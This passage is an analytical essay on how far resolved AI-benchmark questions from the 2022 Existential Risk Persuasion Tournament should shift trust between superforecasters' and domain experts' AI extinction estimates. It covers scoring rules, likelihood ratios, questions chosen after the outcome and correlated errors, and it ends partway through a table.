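# Judging forecasters' reliability from a few correlated AI questions

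## The disagreement and the tools for judging it

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). FRI asked superforecasters and domain experts how likely various global disasters were, including human extinction caused by artificial intelligence (AI). The superforecasters, identified in earlier tournaments by their top records on short-range, mostly geopolitical questions, gave AI extinction by 2100 a median probability of 0.38%. The domain experts, here the participants with professional knowledge of AI, gave it 3%.

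Some of the tournament's short-range questions have since resolved, meaning their answers are now known. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated the pace of AI progress, and superforecasters gave the actual outcomes of four AI questions lower probabilities than domain experts did. Anyone who had been relying on the 0.38% now has to decide whether to give that estimate less weight, and if so, how much less.

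The choice between the two groups can change the conclusions of real arguments. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2023) estimates that the domain experts' forecasts for engineered pandemics imply an annual extinction risk 140 times that implied by the superforecasters' forecasts. In one version of his model, the experts' figures make faster science undesirable for anyone who values the long-run future at more than 100 years of present welfare. That threshold is far higher with the superforecasters' figures.

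### The tournament

FRI counts 169 participants, but published accounts differ on how many were superforecasters and how many were experts. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, and *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* repeats those numbers. Hadshar's own results table, however, lists 88 superforecasters answering the AI extinction question, which is impossible if there were only 80. The two figures were evidently swapped, which would make it 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The experts came from several fields, including nuclear weapons and biology, and the 3% comes from only 29 AI specialists.

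The participants worked in four stages. Each person first forecast alone. FRI then put superforecasters and experts in separate teams and let everyone revise. In the third stage, it merged the two kinds of team so that they could argue with each other. In the last stage, every team read other teams' forecasts and discussions before a final revision. Participants explained their forecasts in writing, and Clancy reports that they typically spent dozens of hours on the work.

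*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, reports that neither side materially changed the other's views. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster more worried about AI than most, thought the format was partly to blame because the organisers had spread the persuasion too thinly over 59 questions. He also noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning among the experts he met, but he saw only a small fraction of the participants, so this remark is only a reason for caution. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes him at length.

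The questions ran from a few years ahead to the end of the century. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that everybody had to forecast the existential risks themselves, for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each person also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, on matters such as the cost of the largest AI experiment, and could answer more of them if they liked. (FRI's count of 172 questions, against the 59 that McCluskey and Clancy mention, presumably treats each date as a question of its own.)

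"Extinction" meant AI causing human extinction or cutting the world's population below 5,000. Hadshar reports the following medians for that event.

| AI extinction by | Superforecasters (88 answers) | Domain experts (29 answers) | Experts' median divided by superforecasters' (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |

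Karger gives the same two figures for 2100 in the interview. People also cite another pair, 6% and 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* shows that these are the two groups' medians for extinction from any cause, although Karger applies them to AI later in the interview.

Neither group is a random sample. Readers who commented on FRI's announcement pointed out that, according to the full tournament report, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. They also noted that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI extinction is common in that movement. The 3% figure is the view of the AI specialists who agreed to spend months on a forecasting contest and then stayed, which may differ from the view of the field.

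FRI also used different incentives for near and distant questions. It promised prizes for accuracy on questions that resolve in 2024 and 2030. Such prizes are impractical for 2100, so for later dates FRI used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for correctly predicting what other superforecasters and experts will answer. Hadshar reports that superforecasters did better at this, and that the best performers in both groups gave lower risk estimates. But the superforecasters led only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small social circle whose members have talked about forecasting for years. They did no better than the experts at predicting experts. A high reciprocal score is therefore weak evidence of accuracy about 2100.

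### Scoring a probability forecast

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a precisely defined event. Unless the number is exactly 0 or 1, a single outcome can't prove it wrong, because events with a 20% probability should happen one time in five. An outcome can still be used to score the forecaster, and two scoring rules are in common use.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 60% chance, a second gives it 20%, and it happens. The first scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 and the second (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. If the event had not happened, they would have scored 0.36 and 0.04.

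The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher scores are better, and the best possible score is 0. For the same event, the first forecaster scores ln 0.6 = −0.51 and the second scores ln 0.2 = −1.61.

Under both rules, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. Suppose she believes an event has a 20% chance. If she reports 20%, her expected Brier score is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.160. If she reports 10%, it is 0.2 × 0.81 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.170, which is worse. In general, a person who believes q and reports p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q.

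The Brier score and the log score treat small probabilities differently, which matters here because the disagreement is about small probabilities. If AI did cause extinction by 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% would get a Brier score of 0.992 and the domain experts' 3% would get 0.941, which are almost equally bad (own calculation). Yet the experts would have given the event almost eight times the probability. The log score reflects that difference in full, giving the superforecasters −5.57 and the experts −3.51. Unlike the Brier score, it also connects directly to the arithmetic of updating beliefs on evidence.

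### From scores to trust

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, and it is easiest to use in terms of odds. Odds of 3:1 for a claim mean that it is three times as probable as its rival, which comes to 3/(3 + 1) = 75% if one of the two must be true. Call the rival claims A and B and the evidence E. The ordinary form of the rule is

P(A given E) = P(E given A) × P(A) / P(E).

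Write the same line for B and divide the first by the second. The term P(E) cancels, and what remains is

odds of A against B after the evidence = odds before × P(E given A) / P(E given B).

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. For forecasters, A is the claim that the first forecaster's probabilities are the right ones for this kind of question, and B is the claim that the second's are. Then P(E given A) is the probability the first forecaster gave to what happened, and the likelihood ratio is one forecaster's probability divided by the other's.

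In the example above, the ratio is 0.6/0.2 = 3. A judge who began with no preference, at odds of 1:1, should move to 3:1 in favour of the first forecaster, or from 50% to 75%. A judge who began by trusting the second forecaster four times as much, at 1:4, should move to 3:4, or from 20% to about 43%. Both judges make the same adjustment for the same evidence, but the second judge still trusts the second forecaster more. Many people who admired superforecasters before 2022 are in the second judge's position.

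The two log scores differed by −0.51 − (−1.61) = 1.10, which is the natural logarithm of 3. A lead in log score is therefore the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, and adding leads across questions is the same as multiplying their likelihood ratios. Two questions with a ratio of 3 each would turn odds of 1:1 into 9:1, provided that the second gave new information rather than repeating what the first had shown.

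The method simplifies by treating the two forecasters as the only candidates. It gives a ratio of 3 whether they assigned 60% and 20% to what happened or 3% and 1%. In the second case both forecasters missed badly, and a sensible judge would trust neither very much.

Applying the rule directly to the extinction forecasts would hardly separate the two groups if humanity survives. If humanity reaches 2100 without an AI extinction, superforecasters will have given that outcome 99.62% and domain experts 97%. The likelihood ratio is 1.027 in the superforecasters' favour, and a judge who started at 50% would end at 50.7% (own calculation). It would take about 41 independent questions like this, all ending in survival, to produce a combined ratio of 3. Astral Codex Ten likewise argues that survival in one timeline is little evidence of whether 3% or 0.4% was the better forecast. Extinction would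 be stronger evidence, but nobody would be left to use it. Evidence about the two groups' merits therefore has to come from other questions, and its value depends heavily on what those questions test.

### Three things that "reliable" can mean

In ordinary speech, a forecaster is reliable if their probabilities come close to what happens, but that can depend on which questions are considered. Three sets of questions are relevant to the XPT, and the quality of the evidence differs greatly between them.

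Superforecasters earned their name for general forecasting skill. The Good Judgment Project, a research group, identified them in a large forecasting tournament in which it competed. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* describes the tournament's questions as covering several domains, with horizons from a few weeks to several months. Karger's examples are foreign elections, the price of gold and whether a country would see protests. Research supports his confidence that superforecasters stay accurate over time on short-run questions like these, and a handful of misses on AI does not erase that record.

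Skill on AI questions is narrower. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes such contests as a way to find out who gives more accurate probabilities on which topics. The topic matters because someone can be excellent on elections and mediocre on machine learning. Before the AI questions had resolved, Hadshar wrote that there was limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical domains like AI. The resolved questions supply some, and they bear most directly on this meaning of reliability.

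Nobody has shown that the forecasters behind the 0.38% and 3% estimates can reliably predict rare catastrophes decades away, which is the skill a reader of those estimates needs them to have. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* concedes that superforecasters have not been evaluated over such a timeframe. The small size of the probabilities adds to the difficulty. Karger points out that most of what researchers know about eliciting forecasts comes from questions whose true answer lies between 20% and 80%, and he says they do not know how to elicit very small probabilities. According to a reader's comment on FRI's announcement, when FRI surveyed the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. An FRI employee, replying in a personal capacity, expected a weaker effect among tournament participants, but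 FRI had not tested that.

Catastrophe questions also depend on different facts. A forecaster may be right about how fast AI improves and wrong about whether it kills everyone. Hadshar's summary of the tournament's arguments includes disputes over whether advanced AI would have reason to harm people, whether humans would hand it critical systems, and how it could reach millions of people in remote places. Results on a mathematics benchmark don't settle any of these disputes. FRI has found no significant correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk.

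It is also unclear which group this uncertainty should count against more. Karger reports that the two groups gave virtually identical answers, about 0.004%, on extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, where there is a long record to count from. This suggests that specialists do not exaggerate every small danger. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts at long range and not at short range. They read this as a sign that people look for confirming evidence when embarrassing feedback is less of a threat. If that is right, good short-range forecasts from the more worried participants are a poor guide to the quality of their long-range ones.

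The first step is to score both groups on the AI questions that have resolved and turn the scores into a likelihood ratio. The second is to shrink that ratio, because one unexpected burst of progress can decide several questions at once. The next steps are to check how well each group did in absolute terms, add whatever later forecasts can contribute, and combine the result with the superforecasters' record from before the tournament. The last steps are to decide how much of the change carries over from short-range AI questions to extinction by 2100, and only then to adjust the weights on the 0.38% and 3% estimates.

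## Listing the resolved questions and scoring each group

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025. These 38 questions cover bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. For four of the AI questions, FRI has published the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Likelihood ratio in the domain experts' favour (own calculation) |
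|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (contest mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Neither group gave any of the four outcomes an even chance.

### What the four questions test

MATH is a collection of problems from contests for strong American high-school students. Models have to produce their own answers rather than choose from a list. Cotra and Piper (2023) recount in *Language models surprised us* that the best model solved about 7% of the problems when the collection came out in January 2021. Computer science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90%. Matthew Barnett, commenting on the article, thought these scores made the problems look harder than they are, because the students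 had one hour for 20 problems and had to calculate by hand.

MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on a wide range of academic and professional subjects. Many of the questions come from practice papers for real exams. Random guessing would score about 25%. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored 44%, and experts answering in their own fields would score about 90%.

QuALITY also uses multiple-choice questions, but each one is about a story or article several thousand words long, so the model has to keep track of the whole text. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the leading mathematics contest for secondary-school students, who have to write full proofs. FRI asked what year an AI would win a gold medal, and AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

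Forecasters in an earlier contest had also underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran a contest in which forecasters at the company Hypermind predicted the best scores for June 2022. Cotra and Piper report that the forecasters expected about 13% on MATH and 57% on MMLU. The best models got 50% and 68%. Almost all of the jump on MATH came from one paper, which appeared on 29 June 2022, in the XPT's first month. XPT participants could revise their forecasts until the end of October, so they had about four months to take that result into account.

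By 1 January 2025 the best MATH score was 94.8%, according to the resolution of Barnett's (2021) question on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. FRI's question may have had slightly different rules, but its outcome must have been close to that.

### What "the probability of the outcome" means

The percentages in the table need explaining because not all four questions asked for a yes or a no. A benchmark score can fall anywhere between 0 and 100, and forecasters don't give a separate probability for each possible score, such as 94.8. Hadshar explains that on the tournament's questions about computing, participants gave their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. FRI presumably collected the benchmark forecasts in the same way. A forecaster whose 95th percentile is 80 thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance of a score above 80.

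To get the probability of one result from five percentiles, an analyst has to draw a curve through them and choose what to measure. The analyst can use the probability of a range around the result (a bin), the probability of a result at least that high (the tail), or the height of the curve at the exact result (the density). FRI does not specify in its summary which it used, and the choice can change the score considerably.

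Suppose the result is 70, and three forecasters had given bell-shaped forecasts. One expected 50 and another expected 60, both with a standard deviation of 10. The last expected 80, with a standard deviation of only 4. (These forecasts are assumptions, and the figures below follow from them.)

| Measure | Expected 50 | Expected 60 | Expected 80 | Ratio, 60 against 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tail, 70 or more | 2.3% | 15.9% | 99.4% | 7.0 |
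| Narrow bin, 65 to 75 | 6.1% | 24.2% | 10.6% | 4.0 |
| Wide bin, 60 to 80 | 15.7% | 47.7% | 50.0% | 3.0 |
| Density at 70 | 0.0054 | 0.0242 | 0.0044 | 4.5 |

The forecaster who expected 60 beats the one who expected 50 on every measure, by a factor of 3 to 7. Over three questions like this one, the combined ratio would be about 28 with wide bins and about 340 with tails.

A more basic defect of the tail is that, when progress was fast, it rewards anyone who forecast even faster progress, however far they overshot. The forecaster who expected 80 was confident and wrong, and thought a result as low as 70 very unlikely. But the tail gives her 99.4%, because it counts all the higher scores she expected that did not happen.

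A likelihood ratio should use either the density at the observed result or the probability of a narrow bin around it. The bin's probability is roughly its width times the density, and the width cancels in the ratio because it is the same for both forecasters. A tail probability is legitimate only if somebody fixed the threshold before the result was known. "Gold by the end of 2025" would qualify if that had been the question.

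This ambiguity probably matters less for MATH than the example suggests. The maximum score is only about five points above 94.8, so "94.8 or more" and a bin at the top of the scale cover nearly the same outcomes. For the IMO, the 2.3% and 8.6% could be the chance of a first gold in exactly 2025 or by 2025. These readings differ only by the probability people gave to an earlier win. The effect on MMLU and QuALITY is harder to judge. Their ratios of 3.5 and 2.2 may exaggerate the domain experts' lead if the figures are tail probabilities, or understate it if they are for wide bins.

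FRI also doesn't specify how it combined individual forecasts into a group forecast. If three people give an outcome probabilities of 1%, 5% and 60%, the median is 5% and the mean is 22%. An analyst could also take the median of each percentile across the group, draw a curve through those medians and read the probability off that curve, which would give another number. FRI most likely used medians of the individual probabilities, since it uses medians for most of its published group forecasts.

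These choices matter more when the group is small. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, only 5 to 7 domain experts answered the computing questions that Hadshar analysed. If similarly few AI specialists answered the benchmark questions, replacing one or two of them could have substantially changed the 21.4% or the 25%, which the ratios in the table don't reflect.

### The questions about computing

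The tournament also included questions about the inputs to AI progress, since better AI comes partly from spending more on the computing that trains it. One question was how much the computing for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Another was what the lowest price of a fixed amount of processing power would be on the same dates. A third was how much less computing it would take to train an image classifier to the standard of AlexNet, a well-known system from 2012.

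Hadshar compared some of the answers with the figures that Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI, used in a 2023 model of AI timelines. Because there were so few AI specialists, "experts" in this comparison means all the tournament's experts, about a third of whom worked in unrelated fields.

| Quantity | Superforecasters | All experts | Epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest experiment | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) | $60 million (2023) |
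| Yearly growth in that spending | 6.4–11% | 5.7–19.5% | 34–91% |
| Years for spending to double (own calculation) | 6.6–11.2 | 3.9–12.5 | 1.1–2.4 |
| Yearly gain in training efficiency (own conversion) | 1.2–1.6 times | 1.4–1.7 times | 1.6–4.5 times |

The growth rates are not resolved forecasts, even though they look very bad for both groups. Nobody in the tournament forecast a yearly growth rate. Hadshar inferred the rates from the groups' figures for 2024 and 2050, so they are averages over 26 years and include any levelling-off that participants expected in the 2030s and 2040s. Epoch's range is for how fast spending would grow if recent trends continued. It is also an 80% interval, while the tournament ranges run from the median 5th percentile to the median 95th.

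Only the 2024 parts of these questions have come due. FRI mentions "other AI progress indicators" among the resolved questions, but its summary gives no probabilities for them. This rules out a likelihood ratio for the computing questions and leaves only a rough comparison of the forecasts with other people's estimates.

The experts did better than the superforecasters on spending. The superforecasters' median for the end of 2024 was already below Epoch's estimate for 2023. They were also fairly sure that spending would stay low, with a median 95th percentile of $70 million. Hadshar found it striking that some tournament forecasts were already inaccurate in 2023, although participants had made them later than Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecasts and for an earlier date. Cotra had forecast that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025, as part of a model of when the computing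 for transformative AI would become affordable.

In their 2023 article, Cotra and Piper again expected the largest run to cross $1 billion by 2025. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* uses $650 million, about midway between Cotra's forecast and a more conservative $300 million. These figures are estimates, and Cotra was defending her own earlier forecast. Still, even $300 million would be more than four times the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the year before.

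Of these comparisons, the one closest to a measured growth rate covers the amount of computing, not its cost. Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* resolved at 31,700 petaFLOPS-days for one date and 321,000 for another, a tenfold difference. (A petaFLOPS-day is a million billion operations a second for a day.) The crowd's median forecast for the date that resolved at 321,000 was 17,000, about 19 times too low.

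Cheaper chips account for some of that increase, because they let a laboratory do more computing on the same budget. But the superforecasters' median forecasts imply that the price of processing power would halve only every 4.1 years. At that rate, falling prices alone would take almost 14 years to produce ten times as much computing (own calculation). Spending must have risen as well, unless chips became cheaper much faster than the superforecasters thought. The Metaculus figures don't show how much spending rose, so we can't use them to tell whether Epoch's 34–91% was right.

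The 2030 forecasts look just as low. Cotra and Piper report that both groups expected the most expensive run in 2030 to cost about $100–180 million. If spending started at Epoch's $60 million in 2023 and grew 34% a year, the bottom of Epoch's range, it would pass $180 million in 2027 (own calculation).

Hadshar quotes many of the participants' reasons for these forecasts. One team noted that training costs seemed stuck at around $10 million. Another calculated that the old trend would have required a $0.2–1.5 billion training run in 2021, whereas GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. Others pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google. Several expected a shortage of text to keep models small, and one team predicted that GPT-4 would not be much larger than DeepMind's Chinchilla. Some participants, however, argued that rich companies were competing hard and had strong incentives to spend. With hindsight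 that was the better argument, but the pessimists were not careless, though they gave a lot of weight to a few flat years.

Discussion may have made the experts' forecasts less accurate. Lukas Finnveden, commenting on Cotra and Piper's article, found in the full tournament report that the experts' forecasts on the spending question started much higher than the superforecasters' and fell after discussion, while the superforecasters' rose a little. If the same happened on the benchmarks, the table at the start of this section compares two groups that had already partly converged, and the experts' initial forecasts may have been better than 24.6% suggests. FRI's summary has no figures by stage to test this.

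The efficiency question is weak evidence whichever way it resolves. Researchers had recorded a 44-fold improvement over AlexNet by May 2019, and one team calculated that the same pace would give a factor of 382 by the end of 2024. But participants noticed that the public record of results was rarely updated and had received no new submissions. Some forecast low values because they assumed that nobody would do further work on it. A low outcome could therefore mean that progress had slowed or that people had stopped reporting it.

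### The naive update

For the four questions with published probabilities, the simplest calculation multiplies the likelihood ratios:

2.30 × 3.47 × 2.16 × 3.74 ≈ 65.

In log scores, superforecasters averaged −2.60 per question and domain experts −1.55, which gives the domain experts a total lead of 4.17 (own calculation).

A judge who started with no preference between the groups would end at 65:1 for the domain experts, or 98.5%, and one who started at 4:1 for the superforecasters would end at 65:4, or 94%. Only a judge who started at 65:1 for the superforecasters would end up undecided. Leaving out any single question still gives odds between 17:1 and 30:1 for the domain experts, so no one result is responsible for the whole effect.

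The figure of 65 is a likelihood ratio. On a typical question, domain experts gave the outcome 2.8 times the probability that superforecasters did, and 2.8 to the fourth power is about 65, allowing for rounding. This doesn't mean that domain experts are 65 times as accurate. Like any likelihood ratio, the figure also doesn't account for the possibility that neither group's probabilities were right.

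Multiplying also requires an assumption of independence. Take MATH and MMLU. If one group's view of AI is correct, the exact probability of both results is

P(MATH result) × P(MMLU result, given the MATH result).

The last term is the probability the group would have given to the MMLU result after learning the MATH result. Nobody collected that number. The naive calculation instead uses the published 7.2% and 25%, which people gave before they knew any of the results. This substitution is correct only if learning of a very high MATH score would not have changed either group's MMLU forecast.

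That is hard to believe. A superforecaster who had learned in 2022 that models would soon solve nearly all of MATH would surely have raised her forecast for exam questions too, since one new language model can set records on both tests. The other pairs of questions are also correlated, to varying degrees, and correcting for this greatly reduces the 65.

Interim results can lead to a more obvious form of double counting. Steinhardt's contest asked for the best scores on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025, as he explains in *AI forecasting two years in*. According to Cotra and Piper, he had already concluded by 2023 that machine learning researchers in the XPT had done reasonably well on MATH and MMLU, while superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. Anyone who updated on that news in 2023 and now applies the full ratios for MATH and MMLU counts much of the same progress twice.

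### Questions chosen after the outcome

The four questions are about a tenth of the 38 that have resolved, and people are discussing them because the results were surprising, which is a poor way to choose evidence. Suppose the two groups were equally skilled, so that each was as likely as the other to do better on any question, and someone sorted the resolved questions by subject into nine sets of four, with two left over. The chance that one group or the other does better on all four questions in a particular set is 1 in 8. The chance that this happens in at least one of the nine sets is about 70% (own calculation, treating the questions as independent), so a clean sweep somewhere in the results is likely even if there is no difference in skill.

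Choosing different questions would have produced a different winner. FRI reports that hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and domain experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters forecast 0.32 million and domain experts 0.60 million. Both groups were too optimistic on both questions, but superforecasters were closer. A judge who looked only at climate technology would trust superforecasters more, but over all 38 questions the two groups scored about the same.

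Even forecasts on MATH can support the opposite conclusion if we choose a different crowd and date. On one date covered by Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, the best score was 69.6%. The crowd's median forecast was 76.3%, and three-quarters of its probability lay above 70.7%, so it had expected faster progress than occurred.

It is still fair to look at AI separately, because the relevant disagreement is about extinction caused by AI, and anybody could have said in 2022 that the AI questions would be the most relevant. Choosing individual AI questions is fair only if the choice doesn't depend on how they turned out. The record here is incomplete, because FRI's summary gives probabilities for the four benchmark results and leaves out the other AI indicators.

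The missing questions could change the result considerably. Two that each favoured superforecasters by a factor of 3 would lower the combined ratio from 65 to about 7, while two that favoured domain experts by the same factor would raise it to about 580 (own calculations). The spending forecasts suggest that at least one missing question would help the experts, so leaving these questions out may not bias the result in their favour. This is a guess until someone scores every AI question whose date has passed.

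The IMO question raises a subtler problem, because a question about when something will happen can resolve early only if it happens early. If no AI had reached gold by mid-2025, the question would still be open, and nobody would have listed it as a success for the superforecasters. If the published figures are read as the chance of gold by 2025, a delay would have given a ratio of 97.7/91.4, or 1.07, in the superforecasters' favor. That ratio is small because both groups thought a delay likely, and it would take about 20 such non-events to cancel the ratio of 3.7 in the domain experts' favor from the gold medal (own calculation). The imbalance would matter only if the tournament contained many open questions of this type, and a fair count would include all of them.

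## Correcting for errors that share one cause

The ratio of 65 is calculated as if the four AI results were separate tests of the two groups, but they were closer to one test repeated four times. The overlap between MATH and MMLU extends to QuALITY and, a little less directly, to the IMO gold medal, because all four results came from the rapid improvement in language models.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collects scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. The best score rose steadily from 2020 to 2025 on every major benchmark, although the benchmarks cover subjects as different as general knowledge, mathematics and programming. Krakauer points to several possible shared causes: the models have the same basic architecture, they learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and laboratories tune them against well-known benchmarks. A forecaster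 who underestimated the effect of these causes would have been too low on all four questions.

### A model with one common surprise

Define a group's error on a question as the result minus what the group expected, in standard deviations so that exam scores and calendar years are comparable. For the IMO question, an earlier gold counts as a higher result. A simple model of the error is

error of group g on question i = b(g) + λ(i) × S + u(g, i).

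The first term, b(g), is the group's bias, or how far it tends to underestimate AI progress in any period. S is the common surprise, or how much faster AI progressed in this period than anyone could reasonably have foreseen. S has the same value for all the questions and both groups. The loading λ(i) is how strongly question i responds to that surprise. The last term is noise specific to the question, such as a team happening to build a system for that one test.

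Researchers use the same structure for benchmark scores. In one model in *AI Cartography* (2026), each benchmark measures a separate, unrelated ability, which the paper describes as the naive assumption of many leaderboards. In another, one general ability, plus noise, accounts for all the scores. Multiplying the four likelihood ratios is like using the first model, because it assumes that the forecast errors are unrelated.

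A judge deciding whom to trust wants to know a forecaster's bias, b, because it will still be there on the next set of questions. But the average error in one period gives only the sum of b and the surprise term, λS. Raising b and lowering λS by the same amount would leave the results unchanged.

Suppose the published percentages are the chances of a result at least as high as the actual one, and the forecasts were bell-shaped. Then the four results were on average roughly 1.4 standard deviations above what superforecasters expected (own calculation). If superforecasters had no bias, they met a burst of progress expected in roughly one of every 12 such periods. If the whole miss was bias, we should expect them to miss by another 1.4 standard deviations next time. We could not determine which is true by adding forty more benchmark questions from the same three years, because averaging over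 questions removes only the noise. We would need another period, with a new value of S.

Comparing the two groups does not solve this problem. Both faced the same surprise, so if we measure their errors in the same units and subtract one from the other, S cancels, but so does the actual outcome. This leaves only the gap between the two forecasts, which anyone could have calculated in October 2022, before any question had resolved. From the outcomes we learn only which group's forecast was closer to the truth, and the common surprise largely decided that for all four questions at once.

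### How many independent questions four are worth

Suppose the errors on n questions each have variance σ², and any two of them have correlation ρ. If the loadings are equal, ρ is the share of the error variance that comes from the common surprise. The variance of the average error is

(1/n²) × [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

The first part of the bracket on the left contains the n variances, and the second part contains the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of questions, each contributing ρσ². If some pairs are more correlated than others, the formula still holds with ρ as the average correlation.

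As n grows, (1 − ρ)/n shrinks towards zero, but ρ doesn't change. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) finds that the error of a group of experts includes the same correlation term, which adding experts doesn't reduce.

With m independent questions, the variance of the average would be σ²/m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the effective sample size,

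m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

This never exceeds 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, for example, a hundred benchmark questions are worth 1.98 independent ones.

The formula comes from research on expert advice. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that several sources with correlated errors carry only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, and they found the upper limits "remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, summarise the result by saying that another correlated expert usually adds very little.

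Researchers have measured high correlations between experts. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) describes a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine estimated its yearly advertising pages for 1965 to 1978. The average correlation between their estimates was 0.60, which would make the 13 people worth about 1.6 independent ones (own calculation). Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting.

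In all of these cases, several experts answered the same question, whereas in the XPT the same group answered several questions. The formula still applies because it assumes only that we have several estimates of one quantity with equally correlated errors. For the XPT, that quantity is the group's bias, and each question gives an estimate of it that is off by the surprise and the noise. But we can't measure ρ in a comparable way. The *Time* staff made estimates for many years, so researchers could see how their answers moved together, while the four AI results come from one period with one value of S. The best we can do is try several values of ρ and consider which are plausible.

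The average log ratio for the four questions is 1.04. Multiplying it by the effective number of questions and converting the result back into a ratio gives the following (own calculations).

| Error correlation ρ | Effective number of questions | Likelihood ratio for the domain experts, scaled to match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 65 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 9.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.1 |

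A correlation ρ of 0.3 removes about six-sevenths of the ratio, and raising ρ from 0.7 to 0.9 hardly changes it. So a judge needs only a rough estimate of ρ, as long as she accepts that it is well above zero.

Scaling the log evidence in this way is an approximation. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (Kahn, 2012) gives it some support, with a model in which experts' log odds follow a bell curve and every pair of experts has the same correlation, ρ. If N experts are equally good, their combined accuracy, measured in log odds, is one expert's accuracy multiplied by N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ]. In Kahn's example, a decision-maker starts at 50%, and two slightly overconfident experts put the event at 70% and 80%. She should move to 88% if their errors are independent, but only to 76% if the correlation is 0.95.

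Kahn also tested the effect of ignoring correlation. In simulations with up to ten experts, the method that assumes independence did as well as his own when the experts were independent, but its scores fell steeply as the correlation and the number of experts rose. His model again covers several experts and one event, so it doesn't prove that four likelihood ratios for four different events should shrink by exactly this factor.

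### The probability of all four results together

The exact way to score a forecaster on several questions at once is by the probability she gave to the whole set of results. That probability depends on how correlated she thought the results were.

Suppose two forecasters both give a 10% chance to a very high MATH score and a 10% chance to a very high MMLU score. One thinks the two are independent, so she gives 1% to both happening. The other thinks a single breakthrough would produce both, so he gives nearly 10%. If both happen, he deserves almost ten times as much credit as she does. But their answers to the separate questions were identical, and we have only answers of that kind from the XPT.

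We can still calculate the limits of the ratio between the two groups' probabilities. If each group thought the four results were independent, superforecasters gave the full set a probability of 0.0031% and domain experts gave it 0.20%, which is the naive ratio of 65. If each group instead thought the results were perfectly dependent, each result would happen once AI progress, measured on a single scale, passed a certain point. Both groups gave the IMO gold their lowest probability, so it would require the most progress, and the other three results would already have happened by then. The probability of all four would therefore be the probability of the IMO gold alone, which is 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for domain experts, a ratio of 3.7.

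For the cases in between, we have to assume a form for the dependence. Suppose each group thought a result would happen if underlying progress in that area passed a threshold, and that these levels of progress had bell-shaped distributions with correlation ρ. Under these assumptions, we calculated the following joint probabilities by numerical integration.

| Correlation each group had in mind | Superforecasters, all four results | Domain experts, all four results | Likelihood ratio | Ratio from scaling |
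|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0031% | 0.20% | 65 | 65 |
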